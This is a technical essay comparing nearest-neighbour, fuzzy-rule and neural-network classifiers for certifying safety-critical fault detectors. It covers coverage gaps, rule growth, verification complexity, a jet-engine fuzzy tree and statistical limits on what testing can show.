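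*A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) compares voting with following the strongest rule on 30 real datasets, using the same learned rules for both. Scores are out of 100 and average performance over the classes. On a diabetes dataset, voting scored 66.4 and the strongest rule 57.8. On a dataset about smokers, after a shorter training run, voting scored 71.2 and the strongest rule 82.7. Neither method is reliably better, so developers need to test the rules with the method that will use them.

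### Inputs that no rule covers

If the membership functions leave a gap, a reading in the gap has no label and no rule fires. In a MathWorks example, "negative" fades to zero at −0.25 and "positive" begins at 0.25. For an input of 0, the program returns 2.3873, the middle of the output range. According to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions*, the program issues a warning by default, and the developer can turn the warning into an error or switch it off.

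The middle of the motor detector's range is 0.5, exactly the fault threshold, so an input that no rule covers would count as a fault. It would count as healthy if the programmer had typed "above 0.5" instead of "0.5 or above". The system that Shiraishi and colleagues used picks a class at random when no rule applies, so the same input can get different labels at different times. Returning an explicit "no answer" would be safer than either method.

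Inputs that the rules barely cover are harder to notice. In the three-rule example of Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues, the first feature has the labels "low", "medium" and "high", but no rule mentions "medium". A value of 5 is fully medium and also high to a degree of about 0.009. Unless the second feature is high, only the rule for a high first feature fires, so it determines the class, just as it would for a fully high value.

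A weighted average hides the same problem, because dividing by the total firing strength scales up even tiny strengths so that they sum to 1. Bell-shaped membership functions make this worse, because they never quite reach zero, so some rule always fires. Suppose "low" and "high" are bell curves centred at 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. A reading of 3, perhaps from a broken sensor, has a membership of about 10⁻¹⁴ in "high" and far less in "low". After the division, "high" has practically all the weight.

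Before dividing, a program can check the total firing strength and refuse to classify the input if the total is below a minimum. This check is useless for the detector in the worked example, because its firing strengths add up to 1 by design. Like kNN, that detector needs a separate check on whether an input resembles anything its developers planned for.

### Contradictions and overlaps

Suppose someone adds a fifth rule to the detector that contradicts an existing one by setting the output to 0 when vibration and temperature are both high. The program runs without an error and averages the new rule with the old ones, giving an output of (0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6ab) / (1 + ab). This reaches 0.5 only when both readings are exactly 1, so the detector almost never reports a fault. In a strongest-rule system, the two contradictory rules would always tie, and the tie-breaking rule would determine whether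 the detector ever reports a fault when both readings are high.

A reviewer can spot this among five rules, and automatic checks can find such pairs in larger rule bases. Deciding which overlaps are mistakes is harder. The low–high and high–high rules also fire together and have different outputs, but the system is meant to blend them. When two rules have similar but not identical conditions, only the developers' intentions distinguish a useful blend from a contradiction.

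A score near 0.5 can mean that the rules conflict or that hardly any rule applies. Shiraishi and colleagues separate the two cases by dividing the belief for each rule among the classes and "I don't know", then combining the results across all the rules. In their two-class example, the combined belief in "I don't know" was close to zero where training examples of both classes were mixed, and the rest was split about evenly between the classes. The belief in "I don't know" was large where there were no training examples.

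The "I don't know" value would be useful for refusing doubtful inputs, but it isn't a probability of error. On one of the 30 datasets, the value averaged more than 95 per cent even though the classifier scored above 99 out of 100. A fixed limit of, say, 50 per cent would have made that classifier refuse many inputs it labelled correctly.

### How the number of rules grows

With m labels for each of n inputs, a table that covers every combination has mⁿ rules. With three labels per input, three inputs need 27 rules, which a person can review in an afternoon, but 13 inputs need 1,594,323. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) notes that the number of rules still grows exponentially or nearly so when the rules are learned from clusters in the data.

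A classifier can have fewer rules if each rule leaves out some inputs. *A Study on Multi-Class Online Fuzzy Classifiers for Dynamic Environments* (2026) does this with a "don't care" label whose degree is always 1, and allows at most two other labels per rule. This reduces the number of rules to m²n(n − 1)/2 + mn + 1, which is 742 for 13 inputs with three labels each. However, no rule can then describe a fault that shows only when three particular readings are high together.

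Another way to reduce the number of rules is to chain small fuzzy systems, so that the output of one becomes an input of the next. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) gives the number of rules for a chain of two-input systems as (n − 1)m². With m = 3, this is 18 rules instead of 27 for three inputs, and 108 for 13 inputs. But each system in the chain passes on a single number, so later systems can't distinguish two situations that gave the same number earlier.

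It may also be unclear what the intermediate numbers mean, although their meanings are obvious in the fuzzy tree of *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), which controls a tank in the computer game StarCraft 2. One node rates how effective a shot would be, another rates how safe it would be for friendly units, and a third combines the two ratings into a bid. The tank fires at the target with the highest bid if that bid is above 50 per cent.

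A genetic algorithm tunes trees of this kind by repeatedly altering and recombining the best candidates. If it scores candidates only by the outcome of the battle, it can favour changes that help to win even if the "safety" rating no longer measures safety. The tree can then perform well with misleading labels.

### How tuning empties labels of meaning

The same thing can happen to the labels of ordinary inputs. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026) write in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* that Sugeno systems come to resemble black boxes when developers tune them for performance alone.

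Suppose "low", "medium" and "high" are bell curves centred at 0, 0.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.125. A reading halfway between the centres of "low" and "medium" belongs to each label to a degree of only 0.14, so the labels are clearly distinct. Now suppose an optimiser reduces the error on the training data by moving the centres of "low" and "medium" to 0.1 apart and doubling the width of the curves. The halfway reading then belongs to each label to a degree of 0.98, and the two labels no longer separate anything a person would regard as different.

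Khaled and colleagues add a step to each round of training to prevent this. The program first fits the rules' outputs, then adjusts the membership functions to reduce the error, and finally adjusts them again to bring the separation between neighbouring labels to a chosen target. In about 5,000 training runs on nine datasets, the method consistently reached the target with competitive accuracy.

Their measure of separation, though, ignores how wide the labels are. It combines only the difference between two labels' centres and the difference between their widths. Two labels with centres 0.5 apart therefore have a separation of 0.5 whether both widths are 0.1 or both are 2, although in the second case they overlap almost entirely. A reviewer should also check the overlap.

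A simpler protection is to fix the membership functions and tune only the rules' outputs. *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) did this for a model that predicts how much water a desalination membrane produces. Experts chose three evenly spaced labels for each of three inputs. The model was about as accurate as systems that derive their labels from clusters in the data.

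They also removed every rule that accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total firing strength over the data. This makes a rule base shorter and easier to read, but it would be dangerous in a fault detector. If 0.5 per cent of the recordings come from failing motors, and one rule fires only for those recordings, its share is about 0.5 per cent and the program deletes it. With bell-shaped membership functions, the other rules still produce an output for a failing motor, so there is no warning that a rule is missing.

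### A fuzzy tree for jet engines

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree that protects its intermediate values from tuning and estimates how many flights a jet engine has left before it fails. The estimate is a number, not a class, but the rules work in the same way, and a maintenance planner would compare the number with a threshold. The data are simulated histories of 99 engines over 7,473 flights. For each flight, the tree uses the average reading from each of 13 sensors during cruise.

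A single table with three labels per sensor would need 1,594,323 rules, more than 200 for every flight in the data, whereas the tree has 411. Ten nodes, each with 27 rules and three sensor inputs, estimate the health of five components (the fan, two compressors and two turbines). Another 45 rules convert these estimates into a damage index from 0 to 1 for each component. The last 96 rules combine the indices, first for each of the engine's two shafts and then into an estimate of remaining life.

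Henry and colleagues trained the tree in stages. They fitted the ten health nodes to the true health values, which a simulation can supply, and then froze the nodes. They set the thresholds of the damage index from the range of health values among worn training engines, so the index has a fixed meaning. An optimiser then tuned the final levels to predict remaining life, but it could not change the meaning of "compressor damage" to improve the prediction.

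On engines set aside for the final test, the typical error (the root mean square) was 11.5 flights. To see how the tree performs on unfamiliar faults, Henry and colleagues also trained it on eight of the nine data files and tested it on the ninth, for each file in turn. The error was between about 10 and 13 flights for eight of the files, but 19.59 for the file in which only the fan wears out. The tree explained only 32 per cent of the variation in remaining life in the fan file, and did almost as poorly, at 34 per cent, in one of the files where all five components wear.

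The fan estimates were dangerously wrong because they overstated remaining life. As the fan wore out, the damage index rose only part of the way. The final levels correctly turn low damage into a long remaining life, so the estimate stayed near its maximum while the engine approached failure.

The sensors seem to be the cause. For each health value, Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three of the 13 sensors, looking for one that follows the value without reacting too strongly to wear on the other shaft. None was good enough for the fan or the low-pressure compressor. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the engine's controller holds the fan speed steady during cruise. Fan wear would then show up as changes in fuel flow and temperature, which other faults also cause.

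The output was smooth, but it was wrong because the inputs didn't contain the necessary information. None of the failures described earlier was involved. For all engines, including those with a worn fan, the design ensures that the tree's labels cover every input, that its estimate lies between zero and a fixed maximum, and that more damage never increases the estimate.

Henry and colleagues argue that the damage index makes such an error visible, since a model without one would give the same estimate with no sign that it had missed the fault. The error is clear in hindsight, when the true remaining life is known. In service, an index that stops rising halfway could also mean that the component is only half worn. The stall is suspicious in these data because simulated wear always continues until the engine fails, whereas real components can stabilise or be repaired. The sensor search is more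 useful to a certifier than the index because it identifies, before deployment, which components the tree can't monitor.

The fixed damage index made the tree less accurate. When Henry and colleagues let the optimiser tune that level too, the error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 flights. In an engine-by-engine comparison, which is less affected by differences between engines, fixing the index added 2.14 flights to the error (95 per cent interval 1.13 to 3.34). With the index fixed, the damage values keep a meaning that someone can check against the simulator. However, they don't always identify the worn part, and nobody tested whether the tree can distinguish the high-pressure compressor from the turbine on the same shaft.

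## Where the comparison with neural networks holds and where it fails

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples.

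A large neural network has too many weights for anyone to review. kNN and fuzzy rules are transparent alternatives for some purposes, but all three are mathematically more similar than they appear.

### One formula under three names

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network is a small neural network in which each hidden unit has a centre. A unit's response to an input at distance d from its centre is e^(−d²/σ²), a bell curve of width σ. Each unit also has a constant, and the network's output is usually the average of these constants, weighted by the responses.

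Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that such a network and a fuzzy system can compute exactly the same function. They set five conditions:

- The network has one unit for each rule.
- Every rule's conclusion is a constant.
- The membership functions within a rule are bell curves of the same width.
- The fuzzy system multiplies degrees to get the firing strength.
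- Both systems compute their output in the same way, as a weighted average or a weighted sum.

The equivalence works because multiplying bell curves adds their exponents. Take a rule whose conditions are "vibration is near 2" and "temperature is near 1". For a reading (a, b), its firing strength is

e^(−(a − 2)²/σ²) × e^(−(b − 1)²/σ²) = e^(−((a − 2)² + (b − 1)²)/σ²).

The exponent now contains the squared straight-line distance from the reading to the point (2, 1), so the rule behaves exactly like a unit centred there.

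Nearest-neighbour methods belong to the same family. *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"* (Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal, 1998) is a critical letter printed with a reply from Jang, who added kernel regression to the list of models that can be made equivalent. Kernel regression resembles kNN, except that every stored example contributes to the prediction and closer ones count for more.

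The kNN detector's three examples, (1, 1) safe, (2, 1) safe and (4, 3) fault, can serve as such rules, with output 0 for "safe" and 1 for "fault". For the reading (3.2, 1.5), the weighted average is 0.23 if σ is 1 and 0.008 if σ is 0.5. As σ shrinks further, the closest example gets nearly all the weight, and the result is kNN with k = 1.

The letter itself pointed out a missing condition. In most fuzzy systems, several rules share a label such as "hot", which means the same in each of them, but an RBF network has no constraint that keeps the corresponding numbers equal. Andersen and colleagues converted a system with four rules and four membership functions into a network. If training moves the centres, converting the network back takes eight membership functions, and "hot" has two definitions for the same input. To prevent this, each membership function must be used in only one rule, or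 training must keep the centres on a grid.

Jang replied that the original claim was only about computing outputs, not about training. That is fair, but it means the equivalence doesn't guarantee that a trained network can be read back as sensible rules.

### Neurons as rules and as stored examples

The neurons in most neural networks add up weighted inputs instead of using centres and distances. In *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997) interpreted networks of this kind as sets of fuzzy rules and argued that they should no longer count as black boxes.

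The translation turns each hidden neuron into a rule with a condition for every input, such as "this input is greater than approximately 3". A new operator replaces "and", combining two degrees of truth p and q into pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). Two degrees of 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5, because the evidence for and against cancels out. A neuron with an S-shaped output function does the same thing when it adds its inputs, so the operator is addition in another notation. The translation is exact, but it doesn't make the network simpler. A neuron with 784 inputs becomes a rule with 784 conditions, which is too many for anyone to review usefully.

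ReLU networks have a similar link to Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1. In this logic, "not x" has the value 1 − x, and one form of "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). The graphs of both consist of flat pieces, like that of a ReLU. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) builds on a proof that ReLU networks with whole-number weights and constants, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, compute exactly the functions that formulas in this logic express. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) traces related results for fractional and real weights, and *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm for extracting a formula from a trained network. But these formulas contain no labels such as "high", so they have little in common with rules an engineer would write.

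Stored examples can also replace a neuron. *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neurons* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2024) notes that two examples are enough for a threshold neuron, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a set value. For example, a neuron with both weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 5 draws the same border as the examples (2, 1) and (4, 3) in the kNN detector.

*On the Information Capacity of Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2023) gives the opposite translation, turning kNN with k = 1 into three layers of threshold neurons. The first layer compares every fault example with every healthy one to determine which is closer to the input. The second detects any fault example that is closer than all the healthy ones, and the third outputs a fault if there is such an example.

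Such translations can be so large that a function small enough to review in one form is far too large to review in the other. With 30,000 examples of each label, the network's first layer has 900 million neurons. *Nearest Neighbor Representations of Neural Circuits* (2024) gives a construction in the other direction for circuits that count how many neurons fire. If the circuit reports a fault when more than 10 of 20 neurons fire, the construction uses 352,716 stored examples.

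### What universal approximation implies

Kosko (1994), in *Fuzzy systems as universal approximators*, proved that a fuzzy system can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Each rule covers a patch of the function's graph, and the system averages the patches where they overlap. With more rules, the patches can be smaller and the fit closer. Neural networks have the same property, and kNN can approximate almost any reasonable labelling if it stores enough examples.

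Fuzzy systems can closely approximate any continuous function, which is a drawback for certification, although people often cite it as a strength. For example, a disastrous detector might give high scores to healthy motors and low scores to failing ones. If its score varies continuously, some fuzzy system reproduces it to within 0.001. Knowing that a detector consists of fuzzy rules therefore does not rule out any dangerous behaviour.

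Guarantees come from restrictions on a particular system. For example, the four-rule motor detector's output changes gradually because of its two broad labels per input and its four rule outputs. With many narrow labels, the output could be arbitrarily steep.

The theorem shows that suitable rules exist, but not that training will find them. A score within 0.01 of the ideal can still give the wrong label where the ideal score is within 0.01 of the threshold. The number of rules is also a problem. *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems* (Kosko, 1998) puts it on the order of k^(n + p − 1) for n inputs and p outputs, where k can be thought of as the number of patches along each dimension. With 13 inputs, one output and k = 10, that is about ten trillion rules.

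In *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019) distinguish approximation from equivalence. Two methods that can both approximate anything may need very different numbers of parameters. Equivalent methods compute exactly the same function with relatively few parameters, as in Jang and Sun's result. *Are fuzzy systems universal approximators?* (1999) reviews the approximation theorems critically.

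### The cost of an exact check

A basic question about a neural network is whether any input in a given range can produce an output in a given range, such as "healthy" for a vibration above 11. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. For an NP-complete question like this one, a proposed input is quick to check, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, can take exponentially long in the worst case. The question remains NP-hard, meaning at least this difficult, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

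*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. With each ReLU fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods answer the question quickly. However, 60 ReLUs have about 10¹⁸ on-off combinations. Many are impossible in a given network, and good tools skip most of the rest, but no known method can always do so.

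Rewriting a neural network as logic doesn't remove the difficulty of checking it. *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) is about representing ReLU networks by Łukasiewicz formulas of moderate size. If a quick translation always produced formulas that were easy to check, the networks would be easy to check too.

**Fuzzy rules.** Suppose a fuzzy table has m triangular labels for each of n inputs, constant conclusions, and degrees that add up to 1, as in the motor detector. The label peaks divide the input space into (m − 1)ⁿ boxes. Within each box, the output follows a single formula of the same type as 0.2a + 0.2b + 0.6ab. If the input ranges are independent, such a formula is largest and smallest at the corners of the region.

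For a vibration between 0.3 and 0.4 and a temperature between 0.5 and 0.6, the scores at the region's four corners range from 0.25 to 0.344. All are below the 0.5 threshold, so these four calculations prove that the label is "healthy" throughout the region.

With three labels for each of 13 inputs, there are 8,192 boxes, and a region within one of them also has 8,192 corners. The full table has 1,594,323 rules. Both the computation and the table grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so a computer that can store the whole table can probably check it too.

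Leaving inputs out of rules makes them easier to read and shortens the rule base, but the rule base can become much harder to check for its size. If each rule mentions only two inputs and each input has two labels, 100 inputs need at most 19,800 rules, yet deciding whether the output of such a system can ever reach a given threshold is NP-hard. This follows from maximum cut, the classic NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of linked points can be split into two groups with at least a given number of links between them. Each point becomes an input, and each link becomes four rules that give 1 if one of its two inputs is high and the other low, and 0 otherwise. The highest possible output then corresponds to the split with the most links between the groups.

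Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, studied how hard it is to compute explanations of k-nearest-neighbour decisions. One problem they considered is whether some input within a given distance of the original gets a different label. The classifier is stable in that region exactly when no such input exists, so their results also apply to certification.

With Euclidean distance and a fixed k, the question can be answered in time that grows polynomially with the numbers of examples and features. The border between two stored examples is flat, so the inputs labelled "fault" form regions with flat sides. A program can compute the distance from the input to each region in turn, and N stored examples produce at most N^(2k) regions.

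Counting the possible sets of deciding neighbours directly gives a smaller number, but it still grows rapidly with k. With 500 fault and 500 healthy examples, a healthy input has at most 500 fault regions to check for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that, under widely believed assumptions, every algorithm for the problem has k in the exponent of its running time.

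With Manhattan distance, the question is NP-complete even for k = 1 and two stored examples, one of each label. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each feature is an item, and changing it uses up part of the permitted total distance and moves the input closer to the other label. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

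Another of their questions is whether a given set of features determines the label, whatever values the other features take. For example, if vibration and temperature determine it, a broken pressure sensor can't change the label. The table also includes Hamming distance, which counts how many yes-or-no features differ.

| Distance (k fixed) | Can the label change within a given distance? | Do the given features fix the label? |
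|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | tractable | tractable |
| Manhattan | NP-complete | tractable for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 |
| Hamming | NP-complete | tractable for k = 1, coNP-complete for k ≥ 3 |

A question is coNP-complete if its opposite is NP-complete. Finding the smallest set of features that determines the label is NP-hard for all three distances, even with k = 1.

The shape of the region also affects how hard the check is. If each sensor has its own error range instead of sharing a total distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses Manhattan distance and k = 1 is easy to check. For each fault example, the program moves every feature as close to that example as its range allows. If some healthy example is still closer, that fault example can't decide the label anywhere in the region.

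Worst-case results don't determine which checks are practical. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1 in under two minutes on a laptop, with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, even for some of the NP-hard questions. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) describes a tool that handled neural networks with up to 50,000 neurons by approximating the set of possible outputs. For all three kinds of classifier, checking ranges from easy to practically impossible, depending more on the particular classifier's size and structure than on its type.

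### Readable is not the same as verified

The strongest argument against the comparison is that kNN and fuzzy classifiers leave a usable record of each decision. If a kNN detector misses a fault, an engineer can look up the k recordings used in the vote and may find that a technician mislabelled one. A fuzzy detector can list its rules with their firing strengths. A neural network's output depends on many weights at once, and usually no single weight corresponds to anything an engineer could check.

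This is an advantage for investigating failures, but it explains only one decision at a time. Knowing that (2, 1) was the nearest example doesn't tell the engineer how large a change in the reading would change the label. With many features, the neighbours may not explain even the one decision. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 4, stored as 784 black or white pixels. Its nearest neighbour is another 4, which explains little. They also computed the smallest change that makes the classifier label the image a 9. This change involves 13 pixels and shows which parts of the digit matter, but finding it takes a separate calculation of the same kind as a stability check.

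Fuzzy systems are also harder to interpret when they have many rules or when each input activates too many of them, as Wu and colleagues note. Even the four-rule motor detector had a boundary that did not appear in any of its rules.

Conversely, a classifier can be verified without being readable. *When to Trust AI*, by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, uses a small network with four hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs as a running example. The first output is z₃ and the second is −2z₃ − z₄, where z₃ and z₄ are the outputs of two of the ReLUs. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so the first output is at least zero and the second is at most zero. This proves that the first output is at least as large as the second for every possible input, even though none of the neurons means anything.

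Readability is more useful for validation. Someone who knows about bearings can look at a rule or a stored recording and object that it makes no sense, but they can't check a proof about a neural network's weights this way.

### Nearest neighbours on learned features

In many kNN systems, a neural network first turns an image, recording or text into a list of numbers, often called an embedding. kNN then searches for the closest stored lists instead of comparing raw inputs. Barceló and colleagues mention that the same kind of search is commonly used to retrieve the passages of a document most relevant to a query.

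The last step still uses real examples, so a reviewer can inspect the neighbours. But the network determines which examples count as close, so the classifier still has the network's problems.

Suppose a proof shows that the label stays the same as long as the features computed by the network move by less than 0.5. The size of the input change this allows depends on how much the network can magnify changes. If it can magnify them by a factor of up to 100, the proof guarantees the same label only for input changes smaller than 0.005. This guarantee requires a reliable upper limit on the factor, which has to come from analysing the network. If the limit is an overestimate, the guarantee is still valid but covers a smaller region.

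The network can also discard information. Take a network with a single neuron that computes max(0, vibration − 7). Readings of 1 and 6.9 both become 0, so the classifier can't distinguish them, whatever the stored examples or k. If some bearings seize at 6.9, the detector will miss them. A check that rejects inputs far from all stored examples won't help, because distance is measured after the network has processed the input, and by then the nearest stored examples are at a distance of exactly zero.

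When a nearest-neighbour classifier uses features computed by a neural network, retraining the network changes the features, distances and neighbours of every stored example. Proofs about the old features no longer apply, even if the examples and their labels are unchanged. A certifier should therefore treat the combined system as a neural network with a readable last step.

### How errors start, spread and get repaired

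Changes that people would hardly notice can alter a neural network's output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which changing one pixel to green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. Fuzzy-logic and nearest-neighbour classifiers can also change their label abruptly, but the cause is usually easier to trace and the repair easier to limit.

| | kNN | Fuzzy rules | Neural network |
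|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | A wrong label, a gap in the examples or a misleading distance | A missing or wrong rule, or an unplanned blend of several rules | A pattern in the weights that gives the wrong output for certain inputs, sometimes after a tiny change |
| How far it spreads | To inputs that have the bad example among their k nearest; far if it is a hub | Wherever the bad rule has a noticeable firing strength | Potentially to any input for which the neurons involved are active |
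| Whether inspection reveals it | A wrong label, often; a bad distance or a gap, rarely | A wrong rule, often; a bad blend, only after calculation | Rarely from the weights alone |
| What a repair changes elsewhere | Relabelling: only inputs that use that example. Rescaling: potentially every input | One conclusion: only where that rule fires. One label: every rule that uses it | Retraining: potentially every input |

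Inspecting a neural network's weights reveals so little partly because very different weights can produce identical behaviour. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives an example of two networks that compute the same function although no simple symmetry turns one into the other. Comparing the weights of two versions of a network therefore doesn't show whether their decisions differ.

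Repairing one weight in a neural network can change its outputs for many inputs. In the small network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, one weight multiplies the output of a neuron that is active whenever the first input is larger than the second. Changing this weight from 3 to 2 alters the network's outputs for half of all possible inputs.

Correcting the label of one kNN example can affect only inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. An engineer can list those test inputs and rerun only them. Changing a fuzzy rule's conclusion by 0.1 changes a weighted-average output by at most 0.1 times the rule's share of the total firing strength, so the effect is small where the rule hardly fires.

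Some repairs to these classifiers have much wider effects. Adding a single extreme recording can change how a feature is scaled, which changes every distance that kNN computes. In a full fuzzy rule table with 13 inputs and three labels per input, redefining "high vibration" affects 531,441 rules. After changes like these, the engineer has to retest the whole classifier, just as after retraining a neural network.

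## What a test set can establish

Testing a classifier means running it on inputs with known labels and counting its errors. A classifier that makes no errors in the test may still fail in use, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often.

### The basic bound

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines a classifier's failure rate as the probability that it mislabels the next input it receives in use. This is a counterpart to the probability of failure on demand that engineers use for conventional protection systems. The rate depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the component will receive, so a detector that mislabels only cold motors fails more often in a cold store than in a bakery.

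Suppose the failure rate is p, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A classifier with a failure rate above 3/n, where n is the number of tests, has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. If it does pass them all, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

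Showing that a classifier fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes 2,995 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million such tests, and less than once in a billion takes about three billion.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this kind of confidence limits how often an unacceptable system would pass. It is not the probability that the claim is true. If a company submits 1,000 detectors that all fail slightly more than once in 1,000 readings, about 50 will pass all 2,995 tests, and the claim will be false for every one of them.

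A few errors don't rule out a claim, but they raise the number of tests. With k errors, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors in n tests would have a probability of 5 per cent:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

| Errors seen | Tests needed to claim less than 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | about 17,000 |

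The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose someone plans 2,995 tests, sees one error, and continues to 4,740 tests, hoping to see no more errors. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 readings then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

### Why testing can't show very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control system whose probability of failure must be at most one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for a failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000.

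Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing the first six bugs reduced a program's failure probability per input from nearly 1 to about 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

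They allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run quickly. Testing a system that handles one input a day would take only 1.3 years at ten inputs a second. Running the inputs quickly would not be enough for a detector that checks a bearing once a day, because somebody also has to judge whether each answer is right. At ten minutes of a technician's time per motor, three billion labels would take 57,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more.

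*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by another route. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. Better statistics can't make up for this, because the first 1,000 hours don't contain enough information.

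The developers' good track record provides only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, similar reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. Ten successes out of ten give about 92 per cent, assuming that the new project is like the old ones.

Combining several classifiers is likely to reduce failures less than it would if they failed independently. If three programs each fail independently once in a million inputs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others. A kNN detector, a fuzzy detector and a neural network work very differently, but if the sensors carry too little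 information about a fault, as with the worn fans in the jet-engine data, all three are likely to miss it.

### What prior evidence and proof can add

An assessor usually has some opinion about the failure rate before testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) mentions evidence that can inform it, such as long successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. A Bayesian calculation expresses this opinion as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results.

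Few people can justify a complete prior, and an arbitrary choice can make the result far too optimistic. Conservative methods therefore ask for only part of it, such as "90 per cent sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000", and use the least favourable prior that fits. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim a rate below b, which is higher than ε. After n clean tests, the assessor can be confident in the claim to a degree of at least

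θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to self-driving cars. The classical bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is 100 times safer needs only 69 million, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

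For the motor detector, with b at one in 1,000 and ε at one in 100,000, the formula gives 755 tests for θ = 0.9 and about 5,200 for θ = 0.1. For θ = 0.95 it gives zero, because the assessor was already 95 per cent confident before testing, so the only question left is where that confidence came from. For a claim of one in a billion, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate 100 times lower would still need about 755 million tests.

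Proof can help more if part of the system is simple enough. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel and a simple one, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Its example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler hard-wired one. Littlewood and Rushby show that the system's probability of failure on demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple channel has any flaw.

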